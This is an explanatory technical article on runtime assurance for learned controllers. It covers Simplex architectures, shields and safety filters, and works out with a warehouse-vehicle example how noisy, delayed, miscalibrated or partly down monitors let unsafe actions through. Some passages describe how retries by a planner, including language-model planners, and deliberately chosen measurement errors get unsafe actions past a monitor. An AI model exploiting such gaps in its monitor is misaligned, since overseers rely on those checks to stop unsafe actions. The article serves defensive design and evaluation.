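# How AI systems fail when their runtime monitors degrade: gradual and sudden loss of safety

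## What a runtime monitor does and how it can partly fail

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and can trigger an intervention when the system's state or next action looks unsafe. Engineers use monitors with controllers they cannot prove safe beforehand. Often the controller is a learned policy, which gets its behaviour from training, such as a neural network that steers a robot. When the monitor intervenes, a switch passes control to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a simple behaviour such as braking to a stop. Runtime assurance is the design approach that relies on the monitor, switch and fallback for safety rather than on the learned policy.

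This approach already works where lives depend on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 training flight over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was the pilot, but the arrangement is the same when it is a neural network.

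Everything in that rescue worked. The outcome is much harder to predict when a monitor still runs but has noisy readings, a half-second delay, or a dead sensor. Safety might decline steadily as the fault worsens, or it might hold up for a while and then collapse.

### One cycle of the loop

The loop repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the system and its surroundings, and software turns the readings into an estimate of the state, including position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. The learned policy uses this estimate to propose an action. The monitor checks the proposal, the state, or both. A switch then sends the motors either the policy's proposal or the fallback's action. Hobbs and colleagues write the whole mechanism as a function that takes the state $x$ and the desired input $u_{des}$ and returns the actual input $u_{act}$. The function must first keep the state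 within its safety limits, and then keep $u_{act}$ as close to $u_{des}$ as it can.

A runtime monitor has to determine whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. Checking that the present state is acceptable is not enough. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set (states that break no rule now) from the safe set (states from which the system, under a particular controller, will never break one). Checking one step ahead does not help much either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is unsafe it may be too late to correct course. The monitor's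 correctness therefore depends on what the fallback can do. If the brakes wear, the true safe set shrinks, but the monitor keeps using the old one.

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop running on a small rover. A neural network drove the rover along a corridor while a monitor, isolated from the network on the same computer, read distances from a lidar (a laser range sensor) ten times a second. Three zones surrounded the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone capped it at 1 m/s, and one in the innermost zone triggered a stop that a human operator had to acknowledge. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the stop came within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They recorded no false alarms and no misses, though their tests covered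 only one corridor and a handful of situations.

### Simplex, shields and safety filters

The rover follows the Simplex architecture, the oldest of the common designs, which was not originally designed for AI. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their control software without shutting down. Plant managers refused good upgrades because one bug could halt production. Simplex runs the new controller while trusted software monitors the plant and can take over. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states in which damage occurs, and hazardous states in between. For continuous variables, they defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. In their demonstration, a computer balanced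 an upside-down pendulum while audience members rewrote its control program and introduced bugs. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrated it with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The system runs the fast program, checks in a single pass that its output is in order, and uses the slow program if the check fails. It also needs a timer in case the fast program never finishes. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea. Its sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range of conditions that a secondary controller, derived from the older 747, can handle.

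In current terms, Simplex has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and switching logic. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. The switching logic gives control to the baseline controller when the system is about to leave that region. When to return control to the advanced controller is a separate design choice.

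A shield is a monitor that removes unsafe actions from a policy's choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two positions for it. The shield can come before the learning agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace the agent's choice only if it is unsafe.

A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as is needed to satisfy a safety condition. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) takes the car's current state and the control input that an algorithm or driver proposes, then applies or modifies that input in real time. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a numerical safety margin that the filter keeps from falling below zero. In a car, such a filter adjusts the steering or throttle only when the margin is close to zero.

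Each design has drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters need online optimisation and can introduce chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands, while a Simplex system gives its advanced controller only as much freedom as the certified region allows. Filters act gradually, but they don't necessarily fail gradually. If a filter places a wall a metre further away than it is, its corrections will still be smooth but will be based on the wrong position.

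### What the usual guarantee assumes

All three designs are attractive because they offer a guarantee that holds whatever the learned policy does. The guarantee depends on an accurate state estimate, a timely verdict, a switch that works, and a fallback adequate to the situation.

Sha and colleagues assumed that the plant's states were observable. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mathematics describes a model of the system, and that the guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model.

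The condition on timing can be made exact. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote machine-checked proofs at NASA for several drone manoeuvres, including one drone following another at a minimum distance. Their monitor does not watch continuously; it samples at least once every $\tau$ seconds. The proof went through only after they required

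$$\tau \le \frac{V_{max} - V_{min}}{A},$$

where $V_{max}$ and $V_{min}$ are the highest and lowest speeds and $A$ is the braking deceleration. In words, the gap between checks must not exceed the time the follower takes to brake from top speed to its lowest speed. The team had not set out with this limit. It emerged while they were constructing the proof.

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) states three requirements for the switch and the fallback that other work often leaves implicit: latency must have a finite bound, switching to the stop behaviour must be instantaneous, and engineers must verify offline that the stop behaviour is safe from every state in which the switch could occur. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize much of the Simplex literature for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switch, and call these assumptions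 "very strong".

Some recent work allows for imperfect verdicts, which is closer to how real monitors behave. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) assigns each time step an upper bound on the probability that the verifier's list of acceptable actions contains a bad one, and allows a further small probability that the design-time certificate itself fails. But the designer fixes these bounds in advance, so the guarantee no longer covers a monitor whose errors grow beyond them in service, just as the NASA proof does not cover a late monitor.

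### Four kinds of partial failure

A partial failure occurs when one of these conditions holds less well than the designer assumed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, lists sensor drift, stale state estimates, communication delay, worn actuators and weak brakes as typical causes. Most partial failures affect the monitor in one of four ways.

Noise is random error in the monitor's measurements. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, a spurious lidar point close to the vehicle would cause a needless stop, which reduces performance but not safety. An error that placed a real obstacle beyond the threshold would let the rover keep driving. The researchers think only a malfunction or deliberate spoofing would cause such an error. That seems reasonable for a lidar in a corridor, but less so for a camera in rain.

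Delay means that a correct verdict arrives late. A robot and its surroundings keep moving while its computers work. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a geometrically correct target can therefore be out of date before the robot acts on it. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors shorten the average response time of neural networks but make individual response times highly variable. Average speed is a poor guide to a monitor's reliability because the monitor has to meet its deadline even when its response is slow. At the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, one skipped lidar cycle uses up 30 centimetres of braking room.

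A miscalibrated monitor may measure accurately and promptly but use the wrong threshold for acting on its measurements. Designers commonly tune an alarm to a target false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases in which the monitor intervenes. The actual rate can differ from the target. For example, an alarm tuned in one building may fire constantly or hardly at all in another. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robot policies that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, bases its calculations on the rate measured in held-out runs rather than the target.

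In a partial outage, or loss of coverage, a monitor stops working for part of the time or stops checking part of what it should. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of monitor for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks that the aircraft is within its permitted operating conditions, another that the image resembles the training data, and a third that the network is behaving normally. If the third stops working, the other two will keep running and report nothing wrong when the network fails on a familiar-looking image taken in permitted weather.

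### Silent faults and detectable ones

A system can respond to a fault in its monitor only if some component detects the fault. In a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, with a motorised pendulum, the monitor ran every two milliseconds and checked, among other things, whether the neural network's output port held a fresh message. An old message meant the network had missed its deadline, and the simple controller took over. The same check works on sensor data and on the monitor's own verdicts, but it can't detect a wrong number in a fresh, well-formed message.

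| Fault | Measure of severity | What a self-check can catch | What stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Size of the measurement error | Readings that jump further than physics allows | Errors of a plausible size |
| Delay | Milliseconds from event to intervention | Old timestamps, missed deadlines | Lag inside a sensor, before it stamps the reading |
| Miscalibration | Distance between the actual and the correct threshold | A change in how often the alarm fires | Misses that lead to no visible harm |
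| Partial outage | Share of time or coverage lost | A message that never comes | An unwatched area that the software treats as clear |

Comparing two sensors makes some silent faults detectable, provided the sensors do not fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power.

When a system detects that it has no valid verdict, it needs a rule for whether to let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for governing autonomous agents, the rule depends on the stakes. If the safety check exceeds its time limit, the system blocks high-risk actions and opens an audit case, while lower-risk actions may proceed with mandatory logging and escalation. Mehmood and colleagues avoid choosing between the two by storing a sequence of commands that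 an earlier check found safe, which the vehicle follows when a new check runs out of time.

Neither rule covers silent faults, in which the monitor returns a wrong verdict rather than none. A system set to fail closed blocks an action when the verdict is missing, so it still lets through an unsafe action that the monitor silently fails to flag.

### Graceful and abrupt failure

Call the distance from full working order the degradation severity, $s$, in whatever unit suits the fault: metres of error, milliseconds of lag, percent of coverage. Let $H(s)$ be the harm to expect over some fixed period, such as a shift. Failure is graceful when harm rises roughly in proportion to severity,

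$$H(s) \approx H(0) + ks,$$

so that small faults have small effects. The constant $k$ may still be large, and a graceful system can be a dangerous one. Failure is abrupt when $H(s)$ stays near $H(0)$ up to some severity $s^*$ and rises steeply beyond it.

The same system can lose safety gradually under one monitor fault and suddenly under another. Suppose a monitor misses a random share of unsafe actions, each of which is a separate chance of an accident. Doubling that share roughly doubles the accidents. Now suppose the monitor catches every unsafe action but reports each one late by the same amount. The delay does no harm while the fallback has time to spare, but once that time is used up, interventions that used to succeed start to fail together. A report that a system "degrades gracefully" is therefore of little use without the fault and the range of severities.

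Real curves are less clean than this. A vehicle meets some obstacles at ten metres and others at two, and the fallback has a different amount of spare time at each distance, so an average over many encounters can change gradually even when each encounter has a sharp threshold. Losing the guarantee is also different from causing harm. The NASA drone proof stops applying as soon as the sampling interval exceeds its limit, but the drones do not begin to collide at that moment, because the proof assumes the worst case and most flights do not meet it. A designer who has lost the guarantee still has to find out where harm begins, usually by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors, delays or outages during a test.

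Lost availability should be plotted as a separate curve from lost safety. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) score a monitor on three separate measures: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and how much it reduces performance. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), researchers can measure these in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the dangerous behaviour it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. A single score would hide the difference between safety and availability, since, as Mehmood and colleagues remark, a monitor can trivially achieve safety alone by rejecting every new command.

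In the robot-arm experiments in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe set when no protective stop was in place. On an alarm, the stop cuts the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes, giving up the task for safety. The rover's designers made the opposite trade, keeping its side zones small because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about two metres across.

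A fault that makes a monitor oversensitive can sharply reduce the system's availability as it worsens, without increasing harm. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. For such robots, each false alarm carries some risk as well as lost work.

### A warehouse vehicle as a running example

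Suppose a driverless vehicle carries goods around a warehouse at 2 m/s. A learned policy chooses its speed and steering, making 10,000 decisions a shift. In 1 decision out of 1,000, the policy proposes an action the monitor should stop, such as driving on while someone steps out from between two shelves, so the unsafe-proposal rate is 0.001 per decision. The monitor checks each proposal against the vehicle's sensor readings, and if it rejects one, the fallback brakes the vehicle to a stop. The monitor's miss rate is the share of unsafe proposals it lets pass, also measured per decision here. All figures are illustrative.

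All four faults could easily happen to this vehicle. Dust on the scanner adds noise, and an overloaded processor adds delay. An alarm threshold tuned in wide aisles is wrong for narrow ones, and a dead side sensor leaves a blind area. None of these faults would be easy to notice at first, because 999 of every 1,000 proposals are safe even without a monitor.

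## Estimating the harm when the monitor misses at random

The easiest fault to put numbers on is a monitor that misses a random share of the unsafe proposals it checks. Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions, its policy has an unsafe-proposal rate of $u$, and its monitor has a miss rate of $m$, both per decision. The expected number of unsafe actions that get past the monitor is

$$E = N \times u \times m.$$

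The warehouse vehicle makes 10,000 decisions a shift, so an unsafe-proposal rate of 0.001 gives about 10 unsafe proposals per shift. If the monitor misses 1% of them, about one gets through every ten shifts. If it misses 10%, about one gets through every shift.

Each decision has a probability $um$ of producing an unsafe action that passes. If decisions are independent, the chance of at least one pass in a shift is

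$$1 - (1 - um)^N \approx 1 - e^{-E},$$

which comes to 9.5% at the 1% miss rate and 63% at the 10% rate. The second figure is less than ten times the first because many shifts at the higher rate have two or more passes. The expected count has no such ceiling. It rises by 0.1 passes a shift for every percentage point of miss rate, so the failure is graceful.

Not every pass ends in a collision, since the person may step back or the vehicle may correct itself a moment later. If one pass in 20 causes a collision, a site with ten vehicles working three shifts a day would have about one collision a week at a 1% miss rate. At 10% it would have about three every two days, which is unsafe even though the failure is still graceful.

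### Where the miss rate comes from

A miss rate is specific to a monitor, the policy it works with, and the place where they operate. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for rating the risk of AI systems while they operate, separates a system's rated risk from its true risk. Planning with enough margin can keep the rating under its limit at every step. The true risk can then exceed its own limit only through a dangerous false negative, where the rating is acceptable but the risk is not. *CENTRY* treats the rate of these false negatives as something to measure for each system, because no general value exists for learned monitors.

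The miss rate depends on the policy because it is an average over the situations in which the policy makes unsafe proposals. Suppose the warehouse monitor misses 0.5% of people in the open and 10% of people half hidden by shelves, and one unsafe proposal in 20 involves a half-hidden person. The overall miss rate is then about 1%. A new policy makes 90% fewer unsafe proposals involving people in the open, but just as many involving half-hidden people. Unsafe proposals fall from 10 a shift to 1.45, but the miss rate rises to 3.8%, although the monitor is unchanged. An evaluator who kept using 1% would underestimate the number of unsafe proposals that the monitor passes by a factor of almost four.

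Measuring a low miss rate also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an engineer needs to see the monitor catch about 300 unsafe proposals without a miss. At 10 unsafe proposals a shift, that takes 30 shifts, and someone has to check afterwards which proposals were unsafe.

The harm estimate also depends on whether the miss rate is per sequence or per decision. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns monitors that score a language model's output as the model generates it, defines a missed detection as an unsafe sequence in which no alarm sounds. That definition makes sense if the first alarm ends the sequence, but it would be misleading for a vehicle that brakes and then carries on. With ten unsafe proposals in a shift and a 10% miss rate per decision, the chance that the monitor misses all ten is one in ten billion, while the chance that at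 least one unsafe action gets through is 65%.

### Outages and combined faults

Suppose a monitor is down for a share $d$ of the time and the system fails open. The monitor then misses everything during the outage and its usual share otherwise, so its effective miss rate is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = d + (1 - d)\,m.$$

A monitor that is down 5% of the time and otherwise misses 1% has an effective miss rate of 5.95%. The warehouse vehicle would have about 0.6 misses a shift and a 45% chance of at least one. The outage accounts for 84% of those misses. Cutting the 1% miss rate to 0.1% would lower the effective rate only to 5.1%, while halving the downtime would lower it to 3.5%.

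The formula is accurate only if outages are unrelated to danger. An overloaded processor is more likely to drop checks when the scanner is tracking many people, which is also when unsafe proposals are more likely. If the 5% of downtime covers 30% of the unsafe proposals, the effective miss rate is about 31%, and about three unsafe proposals get through per shift. So $d$ should be the share of unsafe proposals that occur during outages, which an uptime log doesn't show.

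When a fault affects both the policy and the monitor, its effects multiply. Dust on a scanner that feeds both could double the rate of unsafe proposals and double the monitor's miss rate, which would quadruple the number of unsafe proposals that get past the monitor. If both rates rise linearly with the amount of dust, harm rises partly with the square of that amount. The harm curve then bends upward with no threshold, so a straight line fitted to small faults would underestimate the harm from large ones.

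### Adding up the risk over a whole run

The basic estimate needs a figure for how often the policy proposes something unsafe. A designer who expects to replace the policy, or who doesn't trust that figure, can use a bound that leaves it out. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves one by adding up its allowances for error. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is the limit on the chance that the monitor's list of acceptable actions at step $t$ contains an unsafe one, and $\eta$ is the chance that the offline safety proof fails, then over $T$ steps

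$$P(\text{any violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta.$$

A violation requires that the offline proof fails or that at least one list is bad. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

The estimate depends mostly on three assumptions. Every command from the policy to the motors must pass through the monitor. The fallback must be safe from any state the system can reach while every list so far has been good. Each $\bar\alpha_t$ must hold after any history and for any policy, including one that sees the true state and picks the worst entry on the list.

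Because of that last condition, the bound is useful only if the monitor very rarely makes mistakes. If the warehouse monitor had a 1% chance of drawing up a bad list at each of 10,000 steps, the sum would be 100, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the risk below 1% a shift, the risk at each step would have to be about one in a million, even before allowing for $\eta$. The basic estimate is much lower because the vehicle's policy rarely proposes anything unsafe, whereas the bound assumes that the policy takes an unsafe action whenever a mistake by the monitor allows one.

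The paper also gives a form of the bound that does not depend on the number of steps in the run. Suppose the monitor maintains a region that contains the true state throughout the run with probability $1 - \Gamma$, and computes its list deterministically from that region. The bound is then $\Gamma + \eta$. The region has to be right about all its measurements at once, and thirteen independent 95% intervals are all correct together only 51% of the time.

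Sylvester Kaczmarek's 2026 article in *Neurocomputing* concerns a neuromorphic safety monitor for stochastic control loops. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek models the monitor as a random sensor with measured miss and false-alarm rates and a measured distribution of detection delays, and derives a bound on the risk of failure over a finite run. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

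Such a model should include delays because a detection that comes too late is as bad as a miss. In the warehouse estimate, if a share $q$ of correct detections comes too late for the brakes to help, the effective miss rate is $m + (1 - m)q$. If the miss rate $m$ is 1% and $q$ is 2%, the effective miss rate is about 3%.

The share $q$ depends on the slowest responses. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* gives timings for a related design, a supervisor for a robot controller meant for work on and around the Moon. The monitoring and override logic took 0.35 milliseconds at the median and 0.48 at the 99th percentile, well within the 2-millisecond control cycle. But the controller runs 500 cycles a second, so the logic takes longer than 0.48 milliseconds in about five cycles every second, and these timings exclude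 sensor lag.

These calculations are all valid only if errors happen by chance at some rate. Al-Eryani shows that deliberately chosen errors have no such rate and can make safety fail suddenly at a threshold instead of gradually.

### How retries inflate the error

A monitor's error rate for one proposal can be much lower than its error rate for one decision. Many planners, including those built on language models, respond to a rejection by proposing something else, and the system carries out the first proposal that the monitor accepts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* gives an example in which every available action is unsafe. The monitor tests each one against a separate noisy reading and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. After $k$ tries, the chance that an unsafe action has got through is

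$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The planner doesn't have to be looking for a gap in the monitor. It only has to keep trying.

These figures assume that the test errors are independent. If all the tests rely on the same scan, they fail together when the scan misses the person, and the chance of an unsafe action stays at 5% however often the planner tries. The chance is highest if the errors never coincide, because each new try then adds its full 5%. It reaches 50% after ten tries and 100% after 20.

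Usually some of the alternatives are safe. Suppose a share $p$ of the retries is unsafe, the monitor accepts every safe proposal, and the planner may try as often as it likes. An unsafe first proposal then leads to an unsafe action with probability

$$\frac{m}{1 - (1 - m)p}.$$

Suppose the monitor misses 1% of unsafe proposals, and the vehicle retries after each rejection until a proposal is approved. If the first proposal is unsafe, the chance that an unsafe one eventually gets through is 2% when half the retries are unsafe, 9% when nine-tenths are, and 100% when all of them are. Retries add little risk in an open aisle. They add the most when the vehicle is boxed in and has no safe action to propose, which is when it most needs the monitor. A classic Simplex system avoids this problem by giving control to the fallback after the first rejection.

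The paper solves this by certifying a set of actions before the policy chooses one. The monitor works out which states it cannot rule out, then lists only the actions that are safe in all of them. If the scanner places a person somewhere between four and six metres ahead, the list contains only speeds from which the vehicle can stop within four metres. The policy can then make any number of proposals without creating new chances for error, because each is checked against the same list. An unsafe action can get through only if the list contains one. The paper proves that, against the worst possible policy, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the list contains an unsafe action.

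Building the list by running the old test on each action separately doesn't help, because with ten unsafe candidates the list still has a 40% chance of containing at least one of them. Skipping the check when the policy reports high confidence can also undo the remedy, because the guarantee would then depend on the policy. The monitor can still safely narrow its list to the actions that the policy suggests.

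### When two situations look alike

A larger sensor error widens the range of states that the monitor cannot rule out, which leaves fewer actions it can allow. As long as the monitor has an accurate estimate of its sensor noise, noise limits what the vehicle can do before it reduces safety. There is a limit to how well any monitor can balance safety against what the vehicle can do.

Take two situations that the sensors can barely tell apart, an empty aisle and an aisle with a person behind the end of a shelf. Driving on is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Let $1 - \beta$ be the chance that the monitor permits driving on when the aisle is empty, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the largest acceptable chance that its list is wrong when the person is there. Let $\delta$ measure how differently the sensor readings behave in the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable.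 The paper proves that

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The monitor's decision depends only on the readings, so its probability of permitting the action can differ between the two situations by at most $\delta$. If it permits driving on with probability $1 - \beta$ when the aisle is empty, it wrongly permits driving on with probability at least $1 - \beta - \delta$ when the person is there.

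If the side sensor is dead and the vehicle has no other view of the aisle, $\delta$ is 0. A vehicle that drives on 90% of the time when the aisle is empty then also drives on 90% of the time towards a hidden person. A monitor can permit 95% of safe moves and at most 1% of unsafe ones only if $\delta$ is at least 0.94. If dust lowers $\delta$ to 0.6, a monitor that still permits 95% of safe moves must permit at least 35% of unsafe ones. The minimum error rises by the same amount that $\delta$ falls, so the limit itself changes gradually.

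Better software cannot remove this limit, because the proof covers every possible rule for turning readings into permissions. The designer can instead change the situation, for example by adding a barrier to keep people out of the blind area or by making the vehicle go slowly enough to be safe in both cases. If no action is safe in both, control has to pass to the fallback.

### What a second monitor adds

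A second monitor would greatly reduce misses if the two monitors missed independently. If each missed 1% of unsafe proposals, both would miss the same one only 0.01% of the time, and the warehouse vehicle would go from one pass every ten shifts to one every thousand.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as glare that blinds both cameras. Glare then defeats both monitors on 0.1% of unsafe proposals. Each monitor also misses 0.9% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide on about 0.008%. Together,

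$$0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

or 0.11%, which is eleven times the figure for independent monitors and means a pass about every 93 shifts. A third monitor with the same weakness would bring the rate down only to 0.10%. Glare sets a floor, and the only way to lower it is to do something about glare.

A designer could easily overlook this much overlap, because the statistical correlation between the two monitors' misses is only about 0.1. In 3,000 unsafe proposals, independent monitors would produce 0.3 joint misses on average, and the monitors that share a weakness to glare would produce about three. The vehicle would need 300 shifts to make that many unsafe proposals, so counting joint misses in service is a slow way to test for independence. Multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates to get 0.01% assumes that their misses have unrelated causes.

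Separating the components by design is more practical. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) compares designs in which a safety layer backs up learned perception. If either of two independent faults, with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$, can make the system fail, its failure probability is $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$. A separate safety layer that finds obstacles from lidar data by a verifiable method reduces this to $f_1$, because a fault in the learned detector no longer spreads. If $f_1$ is 0.1% and $f_2$ is 1%, the failure probability drops from about 1.1% to 0.1%.

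The benefit depends on keeping the safety layer's inputs separate from the output of the learned stages upstream. The paper proves that the guarantee no longer holds otherwise, because an error in those stages could mislead both detectors. The paper does allow the learned lane detector to help judge how critical an obstacle is, but this cooperative version lowers the failure probability less than full separation does.

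### Shields that allow for their own misperception

A monitor can allow for unreliable sensors when it estimates risk. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft on final approach to a runway that a maintenance vehicle might cross. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position with known error probabilities. From the sequence of reports, the monitor calculates the probability of each possible true state, then averages the risk across those states, weighted by probability. Where the model doesn't specify how the vehicle behaves, the monitor uses the worst case. Tracking every possibility directly can take exponentially growing memory, so the paper reformulates the calculation to run in polynomial time.

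*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the probabilities be known. Its method learns a range for each probability from simulated runs, and the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those ranges. If the true model lies within the ranges, the estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensor readings. Even an ideal monitor can misjudge a particular landing, because it has only the sensor readings.

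Two studies applied similar ideas to shields. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) simulated a small robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network used a camera image to place the robot in one of 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. They then applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the single answer with a set of answers and uses separate calibration data to make the set contain the true state with a chosen probability, here 95%, 99% or 99.5%. The shield allowed a move only if it was acceptable in every state in the set. If no move qualified, the robot was stuck.

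Higher confidence levels led to fewer failures, but the sets grew larger and the robot got stuck more often. The robot completed more runs at 95% than with an ordinary shield that used the network's single answer, but fewer at the higher levels.

The study also proved a bound for shields with perfect perception. If the agent starts safe and never gets stuck, and every permitted move has a risk of at most $\lambda$, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$. Even the strictest setting in the experiments, a $\lambda$ of 0.1, allows a risk of failure of up to 96% over 30 steps, the longest run examined.

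Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if the calibration data resemble the data in service. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot spends more time in some positions than in others. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore measured the network's errors separately for each true state. Those error rates stay the same when a different controller visits the states in different proportions, but they can change if the lighting or the camera changes.

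The shield puts a confidence interval around each error rate and tracks every belief about the true state that fits the readings so far. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under the least favourable of those beliefs. In a two-state example from the paper, the probability of being in state 1 starts between 40% and 60%. The shield then gets a reading that state 1 produces 70% to 90% of the time and state 2 produces 20% to 40% of the time, which moves the probability of state 1 to between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 60%, the shield blocks it because the probability could be as low as 54%.

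The guarantee for this shield also shrinks with every step. If $\beta$ is now the threshold and $\gamma$ is the chance that an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one more step, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. In the taxiing task, $\gamma$ was 1 and runs lasted 20 steps, so even the strictest threshold tested, 0.95, guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe throughout a run.

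The researchers ran each shield 200 times per setting. For two of their tasks, the table gives each shield's results at the threshold where it failed least often. The "single belief" shield treats the measured error rates as exact.

| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
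| Taxiing | Least favourable belief | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle grid | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle grid | Least favourable belief | 6% | 80% | 14% |

With 200 runs, a result near 25% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the ten-point drop in taxiing failures is suggestive but not conclusive. In the obstacle grid, where 50 states produce only three different readings, the more cautious shield avoided failures largely by stopping. That shield required too much computation to test on the other two tasks. In one of these, a pole-balancing task whose readings almost identify the state, each of the simpler shields completed roughly 97% to 99% of runs at its best setting, which left little room for improvement.

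The researchers repeated the taxiing runs with the worst error rates within the measured intervals. With the cautious shield, failures rose only from 25.5% to 27%, while stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The extra perception errors mostly reduced availability rather than safety, but only because they stayed within the intervals the shield was designed to handle.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the earlier study's perception data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%. The shield that assumes the least favourable belief failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. When they tuned both methods to complete as many runs as possible, the conformal shield completed 25% and failed in nearly all the rest, while the single-belief shield completed 38%.

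## Finding how much delay the monitor can tolerate

The delay budget is the longest total lag at which the fallback can still prevent harm. A monitor that is always right but always late causes no harm until its lag exceeds this budget, whereas random misses cause harm in proportion to their rate. A designer can estimate the budget from a few distances and speeds.

### The budget for the warehouse vehicle

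The budget is the spare distance divided by the closing speed:

$$B = \frac{d_{trigger} - d_{stop}}{v}.$$

Here $d_{trigger}$ is the distance at which an obstacle should trigger the monitor, $d_{stop}$ is the distance the vehicle needs to brake to a stop, and $v$ is its speed toward the obstacle.

The warehouse vehicle travels at 2 m/s. If it brakes at $a$ = 2 m/s², it needs $v^2/2a$ = 1 m to stop. A trigger distance of 1.5 m leaves half a metre to spare, which the vehicle covers in 0.25 seconds. If the total lag $L$ is longer than that, the vehicle hits the obstacle at

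$$v_{hit} = \sqrt{2av(L - B)}.$$

| Total lag | Impact speed | Share of the original energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s or less | no contact | none |
| 0.26 s | 0.28 m/s | 2% |
| 0.30 s | 0.63 m/s | 10% |
| 0.50 s | 1.41 m/s | 50% |
| 0.75 s | 2.00 m/s | 100% |

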